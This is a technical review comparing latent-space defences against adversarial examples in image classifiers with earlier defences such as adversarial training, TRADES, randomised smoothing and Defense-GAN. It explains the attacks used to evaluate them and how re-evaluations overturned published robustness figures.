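# Latent-space defences against adversarial examples, compared with earlier defences

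## Adversarial examples, latent representations and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberately chosen change so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. The best-studied examples are photographs. A person usually notices no difference in the altered picture, but a network that classified the original correctly assigns it to another class. Researchers have been proposing defences for more than a decade. One group, latent-space defences, deals with the network's latent representation of an input, which is the set of numbers a hidden layer computes from it before the network produces an answer. The designer tries to arrange these representations so that a small change to a picture of a cat cannot move its representation into the region where the network answers "dog".

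Judging a latent-space defence requires some knowledge of how attackers search for adversarial examples and how distances between images relate to distances in latent space.

### The attacker's problem

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an early example using GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. Shifting the pixel values of one photograph up or down by 0.007 changed its classification. On that network's scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

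To a classifier F, an image x is a list of numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. During training, a loss function measures how badly the answer F(x) misses the correct class y, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

maximise loss(F(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

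The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and x + δ must still be a valid image. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong class, while a targeted one wants a particular class. The loss is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, because any image within the budget that F misclassifies counts as a success, whatever its loss.

Two percentages summarise a classifier under this test. Clean accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that one can either prove a lower bound on a network's robustness or construct attacks that demonstrate an upper bound. Nearly all published robust accuracies are upper bounds, so they can only be revised downwards,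 by a better attack.

### Norms and budgets

The budget means nothing until someone says how to measure the size of δ. Under the L-infinity norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square all the changes, add them up and take the root. (A third measure, L0, counts how many values changed at all.)

CIFAR-10, the collection on which most defences report results, holds colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. With three colour values per pixel, each image has 3,072 values. The most common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an image file. An attacker who uses all of it makes a change whose L2 length is

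√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

A guarantee that covers every change of L2 length up to 1.74 therefore also covers the whole L-infinity budget. With a smaller limit, the guarantee misses the corners of the permitted box, where every value has changed by the maximum allowed. This matters because the simplest attacks produce changes at those corners.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why tiny changes do so much damage. Suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with weights of average size a. Goodfellow and colleagues consider an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. These small changes add up, and when ε is 8/255 they shift the sum by about 96a. If each value instead moves by ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out, and the sum typically shifts by only about 1.74a if the weights are of similar size. A network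 can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of each change.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets describe real attackers poorly, since someone trying to fool a malware filter has no reason to keep the changes small. They defend the budgets as a minimum standard because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

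### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, needs the least computation of the attacks in common use. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and then moves every value by the full ε in that direction in a single step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an undefended classifier of handwritten digits whose accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM with a large ε of 0.3 per value.

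A single long step works well only if the gradient at the starting image is still a fair guide some distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes short steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and, after each step, moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In their hardest test on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would find examples with much higher loss than PGD does.

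One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on PGD examples, shows how much the choice of attack matters. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network and budget were the same throughout, so the ten-point drop from FGSM to twenty-step PGD came from the attacker taking more steps. Some papers still evaluate with FGSM alone. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) presents a penalty on gradients in latent space and reports that it raised a ResNet-18 network's accuracy under FGSM from 6.84% to 29.14% at 8/255. This is a real gain against FGSM but weak evidence of robustness to PGD.

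Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attacker looks for the smallest change that succeeds, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f compares the network's raw class scores, called logits. It is positive as long as some other class scores higher than the target class and reaches zero once the target draws level. A search over the constant c finds the balance at which the attack just works. The two researchers tried seven versions of f and found a factor of three in quality between the best and the worst. They ranked cross-entropy last, although it is the usual training loss and was then the usual choice for attacks. Carlini-Wagner is not uniformly stronger than PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network above, 30 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss left 46.8% accuracy, one point more than PGD did. Its advantage is that it fails in different places.

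Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons why PGD sometimes fails to find adversarial examples. One is its fixed step size, which can be chosen badly. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and on a computer it can round to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces that certainty without changing the network's decisions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which almost all the gradient's values were zero, so PGD had little gradient information to use. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack worked far better.

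AutoAttack, their remedy, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, then resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR is the same procedure with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
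- Targeted FAB (fast adaptive boundary) searches for a minimal change that crosses the decision boundary, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack is a random search that queries the model up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that uninformative gradients therefore do not hinder it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein used this set of attacks to re-test more than 50 published models and nearly always found lower robust accuracy than originally reported. They proposed the set as a minimal test for new defences, not as an ultimate attack.

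### What the attacker knows

FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can't do this, but can query the model and see its outputs, or build adversarial examples against a substitute model and hope that they transfer. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators assume the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse.

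An attacker's full knowledge of a defence helps only if the attack uses it. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues say that tests without one have "very limited utility", since existing attacks and their default settings were tuned on older defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks. They add that designing such attacks cannot be automated. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. AutoAttack runs the same four procedures against every defence, so it is no substitute for an adaptive attack.

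Three adaptive techniques matter for latent-space defences. The first applies to defences containing a component with no usable gradient, such as one that rounds numbers to the nearest entry in a list. The attacker can run the component unchanged when computing the answer and replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Against a defence that behaves randomly, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. In the third technique, the attacker picks an ordinary image of another class and alters x until its latent representation in some inner layer matches that image's. Tramèr and colleagues found such feature-matching attacks effective against many defences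 that try to detect adversarial examples.

### Gradient masking

Many defences that looked strong had only made the attacker's gradients useless, an effect called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still existed within the perturbation budget, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. Whether or not the designer intends it, gradient masking can come from components that are non-differentiable or numerically unstable, from randomness, or from computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back to the image.

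Athalye and colleagues describe five signs:

- One-step attacks beat iterated ones. In a white-box test PGD should do better than FGSM, and if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, even though the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more.
- Robustness persists at huge budgets. With no limit on the change, any classifier should fall to 0%.
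- A larger budget brings the attacker no more success.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or so, turns up adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed.

Mądry and colleagues mention an example of the third sign, an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 per value. An attacker who can change each value by a little over 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

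The five signs can reveal gradient masking in a defence, but their absence does not rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network. They objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking show none of them. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

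Careful evaluations now combine several kinds of test. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) propose a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states. They report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack for randomised models and averaging gradients over 20 draws. To check for gradient masking, they also test against PGD with 10 to 100 steps, Square Attack, and adversarial examples transferred from a different network. These are largely standard attacks, so an attack designed for the oscillators could still lower the figure.

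### Why a wide latent margin is not enough

Any classifier with a hidden layer splits into two parts at that layer. The encoder g turns the image x into a latent representation z = g(x), and the head h turns z into a class. Latent-space defences mostly train the encoder to produce representations that the head can classify easily and safely.

The latent margin m measures how safe z is by the distance it can move, in any direction, before the head's answer changes. For a head that picks the nearest of several class centres, a lower bound is simple to compute. Suppose z is at distance 2 from the centre of its own class and at distance 8 from the nearest other centre. Moving z by a distance d can increase the first distance by at most d and reduce the second by at most d, so the answer cannot change until d reaches 3, and the margin is at least 3.

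But the attacker moves the image and not z. What counts is how far the encoder carries z when x moves a little, and the Lipschitz constant L measures this. It is the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch the distance between two inputs. Here a local version is enough, one that holds between x and every other image in the region under discussion. Three lines then connect margin and image:

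1. Take any image x′ whose distance from x is less than m/L.
2. By the definition of L, the distance between g(x′) and g(x) is at most L times the distance between x′ and x, and so less than m.
3. By the definition of m, the head gives the same answer for g(x′) as for g(x).

No change shorter than m/L can alter the classification, so the image has a certified radius of at least m/L. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) state this as a theorem in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* and call it "somewhat trivial". Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, had earlier used the relation between a network's Lipschitz constant and the margin of its predictions to derive a lower bound on the size of successful perturbations.

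Two encoders with the same latent margin of 3 can have very different certified radii, even though plots of their latent spaces could look identical. If L is 1.5, the certified radius is 3/1.5 = 2 in the L2 norm. This exceeds 1.74, the longest change allowed by the usual budget of 8/255, so no attack within that budget can succeed on this image. If L is 150, the radius is only 3/150 = 0.02, and the usual budget allows a change 87 times as long. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, a change of length 0.02 is about a tenth of one step in an image file, so rounding would remove it when the file was saved.

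A large latent margin therefore proves nothing by itself, because only its ratio to L matters. If every latent representation is multiplied by 100 and the head is adjusted to match, a margin of 3 becomes 300, but L grows by the same factor and every decision stays the same. Similar scaling happens in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers by a fixed amount, unbounded activations grew so large during training that the perturbation no longer mattered. Forcing L down does not solve the problem either, since Khan and colleagues warn that this also shrinks the distances in latent space from which the margin comes.

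The two spaces are easy to confuse. For example, *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves a corollary called "Certified Robustness", but the perturbation in it is a vector added to the latent representation, not to the image. The corollary gives a value for m, but it can't certify any image without a value for L.

In practice, L is harder to obtain than m. Computing it exactly is intractable (NP-hard) even for two-layer networks, as Khan and colleagues note. An estimate from sampled pairs of images can miss the worst stretch and be too low, which makes the radius m/L look too large. A small certified radius does not show that an adversarial example exists just beyond it, because the encoder's worst stretch may point away from the decision boundary. With L at 150, the proof covers almost no perturbations, and the rest have to be tested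 with the attacks described above. Designers can also limit L during training, using several methods with different drawbacks.

### Learned and declared structure

Latent-space defences shape the representation in two ways. Some add a penalty to the training loss to encourage a property, such as compact classes that are far apart, and let training determine the arrangement (learned structure). Others fix the arrangement before training, for example by assigning each class a point or a set of coordinates, and then train the encoder to match it (declared structure).

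Samanta and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the difference. Many penalties depend only on the inner products between representations, so rotating the entire latent space does not change their value. Such penalties therefore cannot determine which direction belongs to which class. A declaration can assign those directions, and it also lets the designer choose the distances between classes in advance rather than relying on training to produce them. But it cannot ensure that the encoder follows the declared structure on inputs outside the training data, such as adversarial examples. Declared structure usually relies on a penalty too, and leaves L just as unconstrained unless something else limits it. A white-box attacker can also see the declared position of a wrong class and use it as the target of a feature-matching attack.

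The main latent-space defences differ in which part of the system they act on and when. Defense-GAN works outside the classifier, replacing each input image with the closest one that a separate image generator can produce. Related detectors use a separate latent space to flag suspicious inputs. The prototype conformity loss pulls each representation towards a learned centre for its class and pushes it away from the other centres. The Max-Mahalanobis approach instead places the centres as far apart as possible before training and keeps them fixed. Class-conditional activation regularisation reserves a block of coordinates for each class and penalises activity elsewhere. Information bottlenecks limit how much detail about the image the representation can retain, while discrete latent codes replace the representation with entries from a finite list. Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden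 layers during training so that the later layers learn to classify correctly despite the perturbation. Lipschitz-trained prototypes combine class centres with a penalty on how much the encoder magnifies changes in its input, and Gaussian latent classes model each class as a bell-shaped distribution in latent space.

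## Earlier defences and the standard they set

Designers of latent-space defences usually claim an advantage over an older method, which means little unless the older method works. Attackers have reduced several early defences to 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training has held up much better. The best-known early model trained this way lost only three points of its published score when other researchers re-tested it. Adversarial training is still central to the leading models, which depend on it.

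### Defensive distillation and input transformations

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and scales the results so that they add up to 1. In defensive distillation, the designer divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A large T makes the probabilities more even. The designer trains one network at, say, T = 100 and records its probabilities for every training image. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce those probabilities, also at T = 100. In use, the second network runs at T = 1. Training on graded probabilities instead of hard labels was meant to give the second network a smoother function.

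Distillation's main effect was to make the logits very large. For one class to be 148 times as probable as another at temperature T = 100, their logits must differ by 500, because e^(500/100) ≈ 148. At T = 1, the same logits give a ratio of e^500. The predicted probabilities are then so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, which kept the attacks then in use from making progress. Distillation's inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the logits directly, succeeded in 100% of cases, and Khan and colleagues conclude that distillation gives little real security.

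Input transformations leave the classifier alone and process the image before it gets there, in the hope of destroying the attacker's careful pattern. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) tested five:

- cropping and rescaling the image
- reducing the number of colour levels
- JPEG compression
- dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly (total variance minimisation)
- rebuilding the image from small patches of clean images (quilting)

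The best of these defences kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack its inventors tried. The inventors could not break it with a white-box attack, in large part, they thought, because the attacker does not know the defence's random choices.

Athalye and colleagues broke all five defences. They defeated cropping by averaging gradients over many random crops. For JPEG compression and colour reduction, they used BPDA, with the untransformed image as the smooth approximation. Pixel dropping and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so they combined the two techniques to attack them. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. A related defence resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros. Its accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, although its inventors had called an attack over all the random choices "computationally impossible".

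### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples made against its own current weights. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(F_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the previous section, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attacker finds. In practice the two alternate:

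1. Take a batch of training images and their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on every image against the current weights, typically for ten steps.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Move on to the next batch and attack again from scratch, since examples made against the old weights may no longer fool the new ones.

Adversarial training cannot guarantee that a particular image will withstand every change within the budget, because PGD, the attack used in step 2, finds only a good local maximum. If PGD always found the true maximum, a low loss would give that guarantee. The evidence for adversarial training is empirical. When Athalye and colleagues attacked Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, it kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and they could not invalidate the original claims.

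Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. A fairly simple boundary may separate the training images, but it has to be far more complex to also keep a box of half-width ε around each image on the correct side.

The protection is specific to the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey with a testing tool, cites a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case over all attacks, accuracy was lower than random guessing would give.

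### TRADES

Plain adversarial training trains the network only on altered images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) instead treated accuracy on clean images and resistance to alteration as separate goals. Their method, TRADES, is based on two ways a classifier can fail under attack. It may already misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly, but the image lies so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change alters the answer. Robust error is the sum of these two errors, called clean error and boundary error.

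For example, Croce and Hein found that the published TRADES network classified 84.92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 53.08% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031. Its clean error is therefore 15.08% and its boundary error is 84.92 − 53.08 = 31.84%, which add up to a robust error of 46.92%.

The loss has one term for each kind of error:

loss(F(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(F(x) ‖ F(x + δ)).

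The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It penalises any change in the network's output within the budget, whether or not the output was correct, so it can be computed without a label. The designer chooses β to set the balance between the two terms. A larger β makes the output more stable but reduces accuracy on clean images.

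Mądry's network scored 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack, nine points less than TRADES. Not all of the difference comes from the loss. Croce and Hein measured 53.42% for a network that Rice, Wong and Kolter had trained with plain adversarial training, stopping before it overfitted, although that network was also wider.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify individual images for the L2 norm, which neither TRADES nor plain adversarial training can do. *Auto-ART* credits Cohen and colleagues (2019) with establishing the method. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the class with the most votes.

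Suppose the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, but the old and new clouds still overlap. The share can fall only as fast as this overlap allows. The worst possible network for the defender is one whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. In that case the share after the shift is

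Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For every other network the share is at least this large. It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

and R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes, R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. To cover the L2 length of 1.74 that contains the whole 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10, the winning class would need about 99.975% of the votes.

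This is the m/L formula again, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the margin m and 1/σ as L. Noise of standard deviation σ guarantees that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of movement in the image, whatever network is used. Smoothing therefore avoids the hardest part of certifying a latent-space defence, which is finding L for a deep encoder.

Smoothing reduces accuracy and is slow. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but noise of 0.5 on values between 0 and 1 hides much of the picture, which makes it harder to classify. The defender also has to estimate the share p. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p exceeds 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Each certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network. Khan and colleagues cite a simple prototype classifier that certifies an entire test set in roughly the time smoothing takes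 for one CIFAR-10 image. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

### Three re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking built into a defence's design. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. The other two, Mądry's adversarial training and a variant of it with much weaker claims, performed about as advertised.

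A broken defence can weaken a working one, as thermometer encoding, one of the six, did when combined with adversarial training. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which blocks the gradient. The combination appeared to reach 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone, because the network had trained against an attack too weak to expose its real failures.

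Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none had done so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether these tests were good enough. They had picked their thirteen defences from three leading conferences to represent different ideas, and studied each paper and its code before designing an attack. All thirteen defences lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most did no better than a baseline model. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. Many of the defences' designers had reused an attack built to break a different defence. Some had maximised a loss that could reach its peak without the classifier making a mistake, so even a perfect search might have failed to find an adversarial example.

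All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, but the team chose them for variety, so the result does not estimate the failure rate for all defences. The team fixed the selection before knowing the results. The designers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The team also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding.

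Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack without adjustment on 49 deterministic models, 43 of them trained for the L-infinity norm and six for L2. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack that took far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. All nine results for randomised defences also fell, seven of them by more than 10 points. Two latent-space defences were among those with large drops. Robust accuracy fell from 32.32% to 0.28% for a network trained with the prototype conformity loss, and from 31.4% to 0% for one with Max-Mahalanobis centres.

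The table compares published and re-measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0.031 or 8/255, which are almost equal. Athalye and colleagues re-measured thermometer encoding and PixelDefend. Croce and Hein re-measured the rest.

| Defence | Published | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model moves the image towards a more probable one) | 46% | 9% |
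| k-winners-take-all (each layer keeps only its largest activations) | 52.4% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% |

The ten best models in Croce and Hein's test at exactly 8/255 each lost less than five points. The most robust were all variations on adversarial training or fine-tuned versions of it. Since AutoAttack is not adaptive, the scores of the less conventional defences may still be too high.

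### The cost in computation and clean accuracy

Every PGD step needs a pass forwards and backwards through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training update. With ten steps per image, adversarial training therefore takes roughly eleven times as long as normal training. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 100 rounds of training mean 55 million passes instead of 5 million. In one faster version, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used a single step from a random starting point. Their network scored 43.21% under AutoAttack, less than a point below Mądry's, but its clean accuracy was nearly four points lower.

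Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would have been without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares accuracy with and without the defence for 186 models listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defended classifiers with AutoAttack. Compared with an undefended network of the same or a similar design, the defended models lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because no figure had been published for the same one. This makes little difference on CIFAR-10, where the 41 exact matches average a loss of 7.9 points, but more on CIFAR-100, where the ten exact matches average 14.0.

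Whether a robust classifier must be less accurate depends partly on how flexible it is allowed to be. Earlier theorists had constructed problems in which no linear classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) proved a limit on the loss of accuracy when the classifier can divide the input space between two classes in any way.

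The theorem concerns two ideal classifiers. The Bayes classifier gives every point the class that is more probable there, which minimises mistakes on clean inputs. The adversarial classifier minimises mistakes when an attacker can move each point by up to ε. Within any bounded part of the space, either classifier's region for a class can reach beyond the other's by at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners.

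A rough calculation in two dimensions shows where the square root comes from. An attacker can flip any point within ε of the boundary, so a shorter boundary leaves fewer points exposed. Cutting off a corner to a depth r shortens the boundary by about r, which prevents mistakes in proportion to εr. But it also misclassifies an area of about r². The gap in probability between the classes grows with distance from the old boundary, so it is about r in that area, and the cut adds mistakes in proportion to r³. The two effects balance when r is about √ε.

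An earlier bound by two of the three mathematicians was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of values in an input. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values and ε = 0.01, that is 0.9985, which is almost no limit, while √ε is 0.1. But the constants can still grow with d. The version for finite training data also requires a sample of order ε^(−1.5d) at least, which for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 is more than 10^4600 images.

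The theorem gives an upper limit on how much performance an ideal classifier must lose to be robust. This limit is a distance, which nobody can convert into percentage points on CIFAR-10. Still, the theorem suggests that much of the loss Bunzel measured could come from limited network capacity and limited data, which fits Mądry's finding about capacity.

### Current leading scores

MeanSparse is at the top of all four RobustBench rankings in Bunzel's July 2026 figures. It suppresses small variations in a network's features around their average, after adversarial training has finished. The table compares these leaders with plain adversarial training of ResNet-18, a small network that many papers use for comparisons. The ResNet-18 results are from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Each pair gives clean accuracy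 and then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Test | ResNet-18, adversarial training | RobustBench leader |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 85.04% / 44.28% | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 59.26% / 21.26% | 75.13% / 44.78% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | – | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | – | 78.80% / 62.12% |

Even the leading robust models are less accurate on clean images than the best undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right, and the robust leader makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. On ImageNet, the gap in clean accuracy is 12.2 percentage points.

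Much of the 31-point gap in robust accuracy between the two CIFAR-10 networks comes from scale. The leader is a WideResNet with 94 layers and about 366 million weights, more than thirty times as many as ResNet-18. Extra training data also helps, and about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench used it, compared with one of the 30 ImageNet models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which WideResNets trained on large sets of synthetic images became more robust as the network and dataset grew, but robust accuracy levelled off near 90%. This is partly because some images within the budget no longer clearly show their original class and also fool people.

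The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind the research. On CIFAR-10, the coupled-oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues already scores 1.35 points above the leader, though it has not yet been tested with an adaptive attack. Official guidance has also shifted towards other systems. In November, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, published a draft taxonomy of attacks for comment. The draft lists evasion, the usual security term for attacks with adversarial examples, among its keywords, but it focuses on AI agents.

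To set an overall record on CIFAR-10, a new defence must exceed 75.28% accuracy under attack. Tests on a small network with no extra data can still show that an idea works if the result beats 44.28%, provided the comparison uses the same network, data and attack. Whether a defence appears to help can depend on the attack used. Gonçalves and colleagues tested their method, which rescales a hidden layer's activations, on ResNet-18. It raised accuracy by 9.5 points under twenty-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack, reaching 47.28%. Two older methods that suppress suspicious channels in the hidden layers, CAS and CIFS, raised accuracy under PGD by 0.9 and 2.2 points, but both did worse than adversarial training alone under AutoAttack.

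## Defense-GAN and detectors that use a separate latent space

Adversarial training changes the classifier, takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat. Another group of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second model with its own latent space. The second model either replaces the input with a cleaner image or rejects it as suspicious. In principle, the owner of any working classifier could add such a model without knowing which attack to expect.

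### How Defense-GAN cleans an image

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, called a code, into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The defender trains both networks on clean images and then keeps only the generator.

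A code contains far fewer numbers than an image, so the generator can produce only a small part of all possible images. That part should approximate the data manifold, the curved surface on which natural images are thought to lie. Defense-GAN relies on the assumption that adversarial examples lie off this surface. If clean images never contain anything like the attacker's pattern of small changes, the generator should not be able to reproduce it.

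To classify an image x, the system works as follows:

1. Draw R random codes as starting points.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent on the code to reduce the reconstruction error ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Keep the code z* with the smallest error.
4. Give the classifier G(z*) instead of x.

Samangouei et al. mostly used L = 200 and R = 10, which took about 0.7 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time. Clean accuracy depends heavily on the search in practice, although in theory it should not suffer, because a large enough and fully trained generator reproduces every clean image almost exactly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one classifier's clean accuracy at L = 100 rose from 70.4% with one starting point to 98.1% with ten.

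With ten starting points, lengthening the search from 400 steps to 1,600 raised clean accuracy from 98.7% to 99.6% but lowered accuracy under a black-box FGSM attack from 93.3% to 90.8%. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search retains some of the attacker's perturbation. This explanation casts some doubt on the off-manifold assumption, because the generator could not reproduce any part of a perturbation that lay entirely outside its range.

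The table gives accuracy on MNIST for one of their four classifiers, which classified 99.7% of clean images correctly. The first two attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3. MagNet, an earlier defence by Meng and Chen, cleans images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it in a single pass.

| White-box attack | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training with FGSM |
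|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.7% | 98.8% | 19.1% | 65.1% |
| FGSM after a random step | 17.9% | 98.8% | 17.1% | 77.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 14.1% | 98.9% | 3.8% | 7.7% |

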